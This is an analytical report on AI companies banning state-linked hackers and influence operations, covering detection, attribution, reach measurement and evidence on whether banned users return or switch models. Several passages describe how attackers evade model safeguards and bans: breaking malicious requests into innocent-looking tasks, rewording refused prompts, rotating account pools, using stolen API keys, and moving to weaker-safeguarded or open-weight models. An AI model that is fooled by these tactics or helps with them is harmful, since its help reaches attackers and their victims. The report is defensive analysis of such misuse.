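# Do AI companies' account bans on state hackers and influence operations reduce misuse?

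## How AI companies find and ban state-linked accounts

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft close accounts that they link to government hackers and covert propaganda campaigns, and they publish reports on what those accounts did. The companies say this slows attackers down. Some critics doubt it because they think the banned users carry on elsewhere, and others because they think the users were getting little out of the models to begin with.

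In the security industry, an advanced persistent threat (APT) group is a skilled, long-running hacking group, usually backed by a state. An influence operation tries to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. A state-linked actor is a person or group that a company judges to be working for a government or in line with one, on evidence that can be strong or weak.

An account ban ends a user's access to a hosted model, and the company usually closes any linked accounts too. A hosted model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can log requests and refuse them. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained system) and run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see how it is used and has no account to close.

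### The first bans

Public reporting of these bans began on February 14, 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had shut out five state-linked hacking groups. The investigators started with known hackers and then looked for their chatbot use. Microsoft's security team, Microsoft Threat Intelligence, was already tracking more than 300 threat actors, 160 of them tied to states. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) explains that the team gathered evidence from infrastructure it knew these groups used and passed it to OpenAI, which closed the accounts.

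In Microsoft's code names for the groups, Blizzard means Russia, Sleet means North Korea, Sandstorm means Iran, and Typhoon means China. The groups mostly used the models for routine tasks.

- Forest Blizzard, part of Russian military intelligence, asked about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, and wanted help with basic scripts.
- Emerald Sleet looked for think tanks and experts on North Korea, asked about a publicly known flaw in a Microsoft support tool, and drafted text that was probably meant for spear-phishing (deceptive email written for a particular victim).
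- Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft connects to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, generated phishing emails. One posed as an international development agency; another tried to draw prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. The group also asked how to disable antivirus software.
- Charcoal Typhoon debugged scripts, translated messages and asked about commands of the kind an intruder uses once inside a network.
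- Salmon Typhoon treated the model rather like a search engine, with questions about intelligence agencies, notable people and other hacking groups. When it asked for code that looked malicious, the model declined.

In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), OpenAI judged that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber work beyond what was already possible with public non-AI tools. Microsoft had seen no significant attacks using the models and no particularly novel techniques.

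OpenAI based its finding on earlier tests in which the company and outside experts had probed GPT-4 for dangerous abilities. It judged the five groups' activity consistent with the results. Neither company reported measuring the difference between what the groups achieved with a model and what they would have achieved without one. Much of the later argument depends on this difference, which is called uplift.

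Microsoft also announced principles for such cases, under which it would disable the accounts, tell other AI providers when their services turn up in an investigation, exchange information, and inform the public. On May 30, 2024, OpenAI extended the practice to propaganda campaigns, announcing in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) that it had terminated accounts linked to them.

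### From signal to ban

Bans often start with an automated signal. Anthropic trains its detection systems to recognize the traces left in a chatbot's logs when someone plans a campaign, picks its targets or writes its material. Other cases start with a tip. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations, two of which the company found with outside help. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, alerted it to an operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI, which had noticed repeat offenders on its own platform, alerted it to one in Kenya.

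A single prompt rarely shows whether a user is working for a state, because state-linked operators and ordinary customers both use AI to translate text, fix code and build websites. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of threat activity in this "gray zone", so the company looks for patterns of behavior instead of judging each exchange separately.

Investigators then look for linked accounts. In one Anthropic case, an operator in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake news favoring the Awami League party rotated through 29 Claude accounts. In another, about 70 news sites that looked independent shared one hosting setup, which investigators traced to a single Claude account and a French advertising agency. In a hacking case, OpenAI found a ChatGPT account whose registration email address had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

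The company then attributes the activity, judging who the user is and whom they work for. Anthropic tied an operation against the Muslim Brotherhood to officials of the United Arab Emirates with high confidence. In a Chinese operation that tried to recruit informants on Uyghur armed units in Syria, it had only low confidence that the user was a contractor for state security and not the security service itself. OpenAI banned a cluster of Korean-language accounts whose habits matched those of North Korean hackers, but said it could not make the attribution independently. It could ban them anyway because developing malware breaks the rules whoever does it, but any claim about how much states misuse these models depends on attribution.

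The company closes the accounts and sometimes also bars the organization behind them. It then uses what it learned to write new detection rules. Anthropic, for example, expected the Bangladeshi operator to open new accounts, so it built detections around the operation's habits. Finally, companies share indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as domains and network addresses that outsiders can use to detect or block an attacker. They share these with other AI companies, the platforms where the content appeared and, in some cases, the authorities.

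### What the provider can see

An AI provider may see an influence operation's plan, target list and drafts while the operator is still working on them, whereas a social network usually notices the operation once the posts are circulating.

Users also reveal a lot about themselves and their operations in what they type and upload. Iranian propagandists who had carefully hidden their location told Claude their institutions and job titles. Operators in China uploaded a report to ChatGPT on how to set up social media accounts that escape detection, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who used ChatGPT to edit status reports on a much larger program of covert operations, which exposed work that other people were doing without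 ChatGPT.

Companies also use account data: the email address and phone number given at registration, the network connection, and the hours of use. One group in the same OpenAI report wrote emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy, but its members wrote their prompts in the Simplified Chinese characters typical of mainland China and were mostly active during mainland business hours.

AI companies can directly observe only what users do on their own platforms. OpenAI could watch Russian-speaking criminals assemble pieces of malware in ChatGPT, but it could not verify anything they did with the code afterward. Once an influence operation goes live, Anthropic can no longer observe it directly and relies on open-source research, data from other platforms and public reporting. Figures from inside an operation can also be misleading. A Turkish firm used Claude to build dashboards for a network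 of fake accounts aimed at Malaysia. The dashboards recorded engagement in the millions for one official's account, but Anthropic had no way to check the number. The companies' reports are therefore much better evidence of what users attempted than of the results.

Many of these users were not allowed to have accounts. OpenAI does not allow access from China and blocks North Korea, and Anthropic blocks Iran. The Iranian operators got in with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which route a connection through another country. The Chinese operators in OpenAI's June 2026 report also used VPNs. When a company bans such users, they still have the tools they used to get around the access restrictions.

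### What Microsoft has reported since

Microsoft later reported heavier use. In July 2025, it found more than 200 instances of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content, according to AP's *Microsoft* (2025), a news story about the company's annual threat report. That was more than twice the figure for July 2024 and more than ten times the figure for 2023. Some of the rise may reflect better detection, since the count includes only the instances Microsoft found.

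On hacking, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) found that most malicious use still consisted of producing text, code or media, while people chose the targets and decided what to deploy. Its main examples are North Korean. One group, Jasper Sleet, places workers in remote IT jobs at foreign companies under false identities. It has used AI tools to generate lists of plausible names, search job postings for skills to put on résumés, paste its workers' faces into stolen identity documents and disguise their accents in interviews. Once hired, the workers use AI to answer email and write code, much as their colleagues do. This is a clear gray-zone case because a prompt like "help me respond to this email" looks innocent unless the AI company knows who sent it.

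Coral Sleet, another North Korean group, went further by using agentic tools, meaning models that carry out a chain of steps by themselves, to create fake company websites, set up servers and test malware. But Microsoft described attackers' use of such tools as early experimentation that it had not yet seen at scale.

Six months later, most of the hacking operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report had AI carrying out or coordinating the attack. One Russian espionage group, which Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, had AI agents check whether security products were catching its malware and rebuild the malware until it went undetected. Anthropic picked its most notable cases, so they are weak evidence about the typical attacker. But AI did much more in them than the scripting help of 2024, and the "limited, incremental" finding should not be applied to current models without new evidence.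 In the takeaways from its 2026 Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2026) likewise describes AI as shortening attacks and cutting the cost of sophisticated ones, although it is describing attackers in general, not states specifically.

### Counting bans and measuring reach

OpenAI says it disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, and its June 2026 report gives no newer total. That count includes scams and ordinary crime, so the number of state-linked networks is smaller, and a "network" can be a handful of accounts or a large cluster. Microsoft reports thousands of disrupted accounts tied to the fraudulent IT workers but does not say how many, if any, were accounts for using an AI model. Neither figure comes with an estimate of how many state-linked users the companies missed.

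For influence operations, OpenAI and Anthropic at least measure reach the same way. Both use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised while he was an investigator at the research firm Graphika and the Brookings Institution published in 2020. *The Breakout Scale* presents it as a measure that researchers can apply as soon as they find an operation, without knowing whether it has changed anyone's mind. The scale's six categories therefore track where the content traveled.

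| Category | How far the operation spread | Examples from 2026 reports |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Anthropic: pro-government posts in Kenya. OpenAI: Chinese accounts on X attacking US tariffs and technology policy |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Anthropic: the French agency's 70 news sites |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Anthropic: the Iranian propaganda institutions |
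| Four | Beyond social media, into mainstream media | Anthropic: Russian messaging on a Central African radio station |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | None of Anthropic's nine cases |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None of Anthropic's nine cases |

The ratings should be interpreted with care. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, yet it found no evidence that they had reached an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. By Nimmo's definition, that looks more like Category Two. In the Category Four case, the Wagner Group had created and funded the radio station, according to All Eyes on Wagner, so the station was not a neutral outlet deceived by a story.

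The scale also fits some operations better than others. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* accepts it for campaigns meant to go viral but finds it limited for those that do not depend on wide exposure. Part of the Emirati operation, for example, consisted of ghostwriting testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council, where an audience of a few dozen diplomats may be enough.

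AI companies say that bans hinder attackers by taking away tools they had built into their work and by exposing their plans. Some skeptics reply that banned users carry on anyway. They may return to the same provider through new accounts, resellers or stolen credentials, or switch to another model, perhaps an open-weight one that nobody monitors. Other skeptics think the models helped attackers so little that there was not much harm to prevent.

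## The case that bans slow attackers and expose their plans

OpenAI and Anthropic argue that bans and refusals slow operators down, that a provider can catch an operation before it goes live, and that what investigators learn from one account helps others to act. These claims are more plausible than a promise to keep state-linked actors off AI altogether, because they can hold even if bans stop no one permanently. They are also harder to test, because the value of a delay depends on its length, and neither company publishes figures on how long the delays usually last.

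### What an operator loses

OpenAI's argument about time depends on how attackers use its models. In October 2025, OpenAI found that the operators it had banned "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" instead of building new kinds of operation around it (Nimmo, 2025). One group, whose targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American think tanks, used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese and to debug its malware. OpenAI judged that the group gained some efficiency but no new offensive ability. If the group mainly gained speed from the model, a ban would mainly force it to translate and debug more slowly or find another model.

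The same finding limits the argument. An operation that ran before its members had a chatbot can run after they lose one.

Refusals usually set attackers back less than bans do, and sometimes attackers only have to ask again. Anthropic gives one of the few figures, from a case in which an Iranian user was building malware and phishing pages to spy on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less well once the user broke the project into small, innocent-looking tasks. In another case, Claude refused to produce a report on suppressing unrest for a user linked to a Chinese police academy. The user reworded the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens to target. OpenAI's model refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but Chinese operators apparently launched the campaign without its help.

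A ban also disrupts an operation more if the operation needs the model every day. The Bangladeshi fake-news operator ran a program that called Claude to generate each new batch of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts. Banning such an operation stops its output until the operator connects another account or model. But a finished product that the model helped build keeps working after a ban.

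A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering on Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and it can write an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the warrant check removed from the part that writes the dossiers.

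Anthropic closed the consultant's account, which ended the engineering help. But the platform runs on local machines with local models, and Anthropic acknowledges that the ban did not affect it, so nothing changed right away for the people under surveillance. The intelligence service may now find it harder to fix faults and add features, which could matter over several years.

Anthropic uses "disrupted" for both kinds of result. In the part of its report on weapons software, the company defines the word as banning every account it could link to the actor, "which shut down the whole operation". The Malian case does not fit that definition, and neither does a weapons case in which a group in northern Yemen had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline and without Claude. It is safer to read "disrupted" to mean only that Anthropic closed the accounts it found.

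### How early the bans come

An influence operation needs time to gather an audience, so a provider that notices the preparations may be able to act first. Anthropic's largest example is a network of about 70 fake news sites run by LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Operators at the agency registered the domains within ten weeks in mid-2025. They used Claude to write articles and to rewrite real journalists' stories with a political slant, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different audiences. The articles carried the names of invented reporters. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts posted comments. Anthropic believes the agency worked for paying clients and found no evidence that a government directed it.

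Anthropic says it disrupted the network early, before it could build a real audience, and rates the network Category Two on the Breakout Scale. Few real people had engaged with the network's articles by then, but it had already published at least 8,913 of them in about 20 languages.

The dates suggest the same thing. On September 11, 2025, the sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, a strong sign of coordination. Anthropic does not date the ban, but its report covers disruptions from December 2025 onward, so the network seems to have kept its access for at least eleven weeks after those articles appeared.

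The sites' low engagement is weak evidence that the ban worked, because one would expect it with or without a ban. Anthropic observes that influence operations often fail to reach a genuine audience, and most of the content it found drew little or no authentic engagement. A network with almost no readers after thousands of articles may just be bad at attracting them. Still, the ban might have cut off later growth, since the operators designed the articles to raise the sites' search rankings, which takes time.

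A shortage of text may not be what limits influence operations either. OpenAI banned accounts that produced posts for Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X. Some of the posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the social media accounts that published the posts probably mattered more than the use of AI. Banning ChatGPT accounts removes a source of text but leaves those social media accounts active.

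A ban in commercial surveillance is a better example of early action. In June 2026 Anthropic banned the account of a user who was building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, apparently for a vendor called S2T Unlocking Cyberspace. The work was still at the pilot stage. The user had prepared more than 255 fake personas but, as far as Anthropic could tell, had not deployed them, and Anthropic found no sign that the vendor had used the later, more intrusive stages against real targets. The ban therefore seems to have come before the harm. It is less clear how much harm it prevented, because journalists had already found a similar product in a leaked S2T brochure in 2023, and a company that could offer such a system then can presumably finish another one without Claude.

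### What a ban reveals to others

The argument that bans expose attackers' plans holds even if the bans stop nothing, and OpenAI relies on it heavily in its 2026 reports. In February, it drew on status reports that a banned user linked to Chinese law enforcement had edited in ChatGPT. The status reports described "cyber special operations", a program to silence critics at home and abroad that employed at least hundreds of staff and ran thousands of fake accounts across scores of platforms. Its tactics included filing abusive complaints against dissidents' social media accounts, forging documents and impersonating American officials.

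People may exaggerate in status reports, especially to their superiors. OpenAI therefore searched public sources and found online activity consistent with some of the tactics. This makes the reports more credible but does not confirm the size of the program.

In June 2026 OpenAI justified banning two clusters of Chinese accounts almost entirely by what the bans exposed. The accounts' posts had drawn little engagement, but OpenAI said they mattered because they revealed the operators' intentions and the messages they were testing. OpenAI has an interest in this story, because one cluster attacked data center construction and the other had links to accounts spreading false claims that ChatGPT had leaked user data. Still, some of the material is useful regardless of OpenAI's motives. The operators had used ChatGPT to edit plans for keeping backup accounts and separating their activity so that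 Facebook would not notice the coordination, and Facebook's investigators can look for those habits.

Once a provider closes an account, it can no longer see what the user types. Keeping the account open for another week might reveal more about the operation, but it also gives the user another week of help. The companies do not explain how they decide when to close an account.

Sharing can also lead a provider to accounts it had missed. In Kenya, an operator had Claude write political posts in batches of 50, made to look like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary people. The posts praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices and claimed that the opposition was breaking apart ahead of the 2027 election. Anthropic found the operation after OpenAI told it about a returning user on OpenAI's platform. Without that tip, the operator might have kept using Claude after losing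 access to ChatGPT.

However, the stakes in Kenya were small. Anthropic found that the campaign had failed to reach real people, and it saw no evidence of government involvement. The operator also used the same template to advertise shops.

A more serious case, in the Central African Republic, began with a tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui was using Claude to produce daily pro-Russian and anti-French material for a radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. The operator also had Claude draft employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, score the staff's articles, and recommend whom to fire. Claude was also used to forge government documents. It refused the most dangerous request, to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them, and the operator used claims from anonymous sources instead.

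Cooperation helped here, since outside investigators prompted Anthropic's review and independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. But the case is poor evidence that AI companies detect operations before others do. The material was already on the air, and outsiders had spotted the people behind it before Anthropic did. The station also dates from 2017, years before Claude existed. Closing the account meant that producing the station's propaganda took more work, but it left the staff and the transmitter in place.

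Sometimes two companies can each close the part of an operation they control. Following a lead from Meta, OpenAI found a user, probably Russian, who wrote articles and posts about African politics, and Meta removed the Facebook Pages that carried some of them. Neither company controlled the African news websites that had published articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", a scholar who does not appear to exist. OpenAI found that byline on 53 articles.

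Publishing reports on misuse can also help. In 2025 OpenAI read a report by Anthropic and realized that the actor behind one of the cases was one it had banned the year before. However, this also means that the actor was still operating after OpenAI's ban.

### A Russian espionage group

A state intelligence service has more money and patience than an advertising agency, so a ban would presumably hold it back less. Anthropic's main example is GTG-20006, its label for an espionage group it links to Midnight Blizzard. The American and British governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defense companies.

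The group used AI at every stage, from researching targets to sorting stolen data, and automatically rebuilt malware that had been detected. Defenders usually slow hackers down by learning to recognize their tools, which forces the hackers to spend time making new ones. Anthropic argues that automated rebuilding shifts the burden back onto defenders. If a ban takes the model away, the hackers have to do that work themselves again, at least until they connect a replacement. The argument about lost time is therefore stronger for this group than for a propagandist who needs help with translation.

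By the time Anthropic closed the accounts, though, the group had already stolen a great deal of data, which a ban cannot recover. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took the complete software development kit for a drone vision system. It took email from at least eight organizations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. From a government technology authority in North Africa, it took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies.

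The group had also broken into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and used that access to send malware to guests' devices. On July 31, 2026, Microsoft (2026) published a detailed account of the same method, which it attributed to a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft had seen this sub-group running AI-supported operations since February and hijacking traffic on hotel and similar networks since early May. Microsoft called the intrusions "ongoing" and thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation.

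Anthropic does not say when it banned the group. The shared method and attribution suggest that the two companies were watching the same hackers. If so, a ban before July 31 did not end the campaign, and a later ban came after the hackers had been exploiting hotel networks for nearly three months. In either case, the ban did not prevent the campaign, though it may have slowed it.

The cooperation probably did more good. Microsoft could see hijacked networks and infected computers, while Anthropic could see the hackers' planning and tools. Microsoft then published technical details and protective advice that potential victims could use whether or not the hackers still had access to a model. But if the group can replace its malware as fast as Anthropic's account suggests, some of the published indicators of compromise will soon be out of date.

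### Counting bans and measuring their effect

Individual cases can show what a ban might achieve, but the companies choose which cases to publish. A statistical study could in principle provide better evidence, and Anthropic has released one. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the period to 56.1% in the second.

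Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) takes this as evidence that AI is making attackers more dangerous. The figures do not support a critic who says a year of bans failed to deter serious attackers, or a defender who says Anthropic became better at catching them.

Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to map the user's techniques, so the sample may not resemble the other accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse, let alone the attackers it never found. Detection also changed during the year, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

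The percentage of banned accounts that are higher-risk can also rise without any increase in dangerous users. If Anthropic banned 100 higher-risk accounts and 200 low-risk ones in the first half of a year, the higher-risk share would be 33%. If it banned another 100 higher-risk accounts but only 78 low-risk ones in the second half, the share would rise to 56%. Low-risk bans may have fallen because amateurs gave up or because investigators spent less time on them.

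Guru and colleagues do have some evidence that behavior changed. Users asked for more help with tasks that an intruder performs inside a network, such as finding its user accounts, and for less help with phishing. This makes it less likely that the rise comes only from better detection, but the evidence covers only what attackers did before Anthropic banned them. The score also doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Guru and colleagues designed it so that a user with working malware and no known victim could still score highly.

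The more basic problem is that each account's record ends with the ban. The study does not follow the users afterward or compare them with similar attackers who kept their access, so it cannot show whether the bans delayed anyone.

Total ban counts are even less informative. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts for all kinds of violations in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026). The increase could reflect more misuse, more customers, stricter enforcement or better detection. It could also reflect banned users opening new accounts, as the Bangladeshi operator did, in which case less effective bans would produce a higher count.

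To measure the effect of a ban, a company would need to report when an operation began using its model, when it lost access, and what happened to its output in the following weeks. For influence operations, much of this evidence is public. If Anthropic published the date it banned LKM, outside researchers could count the articles on the agency's sites before and after. For hacking, a company such as Microsoft might be able to check whether a group's intrusions slow down when an AI provider closes its accounts.

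For now, the public mostly learns what banned users did next when a provider happens to catch them again. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a ban on a Russian influence operation that the company had already exposed a year earlier. If the operators had hidden better or moved entirely to an unmonitored model, the first ban would have looked like a success.

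## The case that banned users return or switch models

Providers can make it harder for banned users to return by improving detection, but they can do much less to stop those users from switching to another model.

### Coming back to the same provider

Some users prepare for a ban by keeping many accounts. The Bangladeshi fake-news operator, one person in a rural district, had 29 Claude accounts, so closing any one of them would have interrupted very little. A government agency could presumably keep many more in reserve.

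The clearest case of return after a ban involves the alleged copying of a model, rather than hacking or propaganda. Anthropic accuses Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, of illicit distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers without permission to copy its abilities. Anthropic says operators affiliated with Alibaba ran more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, mainly through two pools of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Hackers need far fewer exchanges than a company training a model, so they could manage with fewer spare accounts and would be harder to notice.

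Some of the accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the same reseller networks serve many customers. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organization behind the traffic instead of banning resellers' accounts one at a time. It can also require proof of identity for accounts that appear to be resold or used from a blocked country.

State-linked hackers have taken up similar methods, according to the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). One China-linked group, which mostly targets governments in South and Southeast Asia, used tools that pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Another group that Google links to China tried to use a program that automatically opens and cancels premium accounts, which would give it a steady supply of replacement accounts. Google does not report how long either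 group kept its access, so these cases are better evidence that the groups tried to maintain access than that they succeeded.

Other users never open an account. Customers' software uses an API key, a kind of password, to call a hosted model. Thieves collect these keys from public code, mobile apps and hacked companies, then use them or sell them to illegal resellers. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in a month-long campaign, relying entirely on stolen keys for model access. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

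Anthropic does not link either of these actors to a government, but stolen keys would weaken a ban on a state-linked group in the same way. A stolen key belongs to a real customer's account, so the registration and payment details identify the customer instead of the thief, and closing the account would punish the victim. The provider can cancel the key, but the thief only needs another one to continue.

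A banned hacker who buys access on the black market may unknowingly get a different model. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access advertised as Claude but sent customers' requests to another model. Its software also stole customers' Claude credentials for resale.

### Switching to another model

Many state-linked groups have used models from outside the big American companies, but cases in which a ban made them switch are much harder to find.

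The closest example of a banned user switching models is CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites run by John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who lives in Moscow. In October 2024 the Washington Post reported on documents showing that a Russian military intelligence officer had paid Dougan after the sites began having trouble accessing Western AI systems and he needed his own AI generator. The security company Recorded Future (2025), in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, found that the network was writing its articles with uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3, which it ran on its own servers.

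So losing access, or at least having trouble with it, seems to have led to the switch. The trouble may have come from account bans, but a block on Russian users would have had the same effect. The switch also did not stop CopyCop from adding websites. Recorded Future counted at least 200 new ones between March and September 2025.

In other cases, the order of events is consistent with users switching models after a ban, but the cause is unclear. OpenAI banned an operation it called "A2Z" in 2024 and later recognized it in an Anthropic report. The people behind it may have moved to Claude because of the ban, or they may have been using both models all along. The same uncertainty applies to the Kenyan operator whom OpenAI caught returning to ChatGPT and Anthropic then found on Claude.

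OpenAI reported in October 2025 that using several models at once had become more common. The Russian operation "Stop News" had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. The hackers who targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry also asked ChatGPT what they could automate with DeepSeek, though OpenAI could not confirm that they automated anything with it. An operator who already uses several models has less to rebuild when one company bans their account.

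Refusals can also push users elsewhere. In mid-October 2025, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The user wanted to post and amplify negative comments, send Japanese politicians complaints from fake foreign residents, and stir up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on a campaign that followed much the same plan.

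OpenAI found matching hashtags and memes online that did not appear to come from its models. It does not know what the operators used instead. In other reports, the user claimed that police teams in the same province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines, but OpenAI could not confirm this. People could also have written much of the material themselves, since the user claimed that 300 operators worked on influence operations in that province alone.

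The campaign reached hardly anyone. A month after it began, the videos on one of its YouTube channels had at most four views each, and the most popular meme that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108. ChatGPT's refusal was probably not the reason, since the user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead because this user kept access to ChatGPT after the refusal. If OpenAI had banned the user immediately, it would not have seen the status reports. The user also chose ChatGPT for editing even though colleagues supposedly had local models, which suggests that the local models were worse at editing or less convenient.

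Users can switch to another model without leaving the monitored companies. Anthropic says that Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, then Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up because Fable's safeguards interfered. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker. Strict safeguards at one company can therefore lead users to switch to the competitor with the weakest safeguards.

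Other evidence shows only that attackers use open-weight models. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware that sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and received commands to collect information and documents from the infected computer. CERT-UA linked the malware with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian military intelligence group. APT28, which Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, was one of the five groups that lost their OpenAI accounts in February 2024. Nothing indicates that the ban led the group to switch models. The malware was discovered 17 months after the ban, and writing commands for malware is quite different from the research and scripting help the group had sought from ChatGPT.

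APT28 also relied on an outside host to run Qwen. Its malware reached the model through Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, and Hugging Face could have cut off the malware's access. Attackers who use an open-weight model avoid monitoring only if they run it themselves or find a host that does not monitor users.

The broadest finding comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which reported on November 24, 2026, that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use hacking frameworks, programs that let AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. The NCSC linked the attackers' lower costs to these frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex,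 the most prominent framework.

The NCSC's finding fits the critics' argument because it covers both ways around a ban. But the agency does not estimate how many attackers use each one or say that bans led them to do so. Many may have chosen an open-weight model from the start because it was cheap.

### Who can see a substitute

Outsiders often cannot tell which model an attacker used. Google found criminals preparing to exploit a previously unknown software flaw and concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped them. Google did not think the model was Gemini but did not identify which one it was. The criminals could have used an open-weight model or a competitor's hosted one.

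Some underground services that advertise their own criminal models run on other companies' models. Google investigated one called Xanthorox and found that it ran on commercial products, including Gemini (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, February 2026). The security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold to criminals and found that one was built on xAI's hosted Grok and the other on Mistral's open-weight Mixtral (*WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, 2025). A provider that finds a service like Xanthorox can cut off its access, although the service's customers may think they are no longer using a monitored company's model.

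The same thing can happen with ordinary Chinese services. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and collected the answers for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One came from a user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who thought Kimi was analyzing camera footage of a person under surveillance. DeepSeek forwarded requests from someone working with data from a Russian defense agency. Neither user had reason to think an American company could see the work.

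None of this helps when the model runs on the user's own computer. Mali's surveillance platform, for instance, runs on local models and kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant who built it. Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledges that there are "no direct mitigations" that prevent attackers from developing their own AI tools.

Meta can remove an influence operation's Facebook accounts, and remove new ones when the operators return, but it cannot recall the copies of Llama 3 that CopyCop downloaded. Llama's terms of use forbid disinformation and malicious code, but Meta has no technical way to enforce them on somebody else's server. A stricter release policy would only help with future models. Llama 3 was already available to download when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

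### How good the substitutes are

If a banned user can do the same work equally well with a free model, the ban does almost nothing but delay them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argue that these models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add beyond what people could already do with other tools.

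In their six-step framework, an analyst names the threat, works out how much of the risk existed before the model, identifies the defenses that already existed, gathers evidence of the added risk, asks how easily society could defend against it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to research on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and other misuse, they found the research too thin to establish the added risk. Their finding was about much weaker models than today's, but the framework still applies. To assess bans, an analyst would instead ask how much a hosted model adds beyond the models that a banned user can still get.

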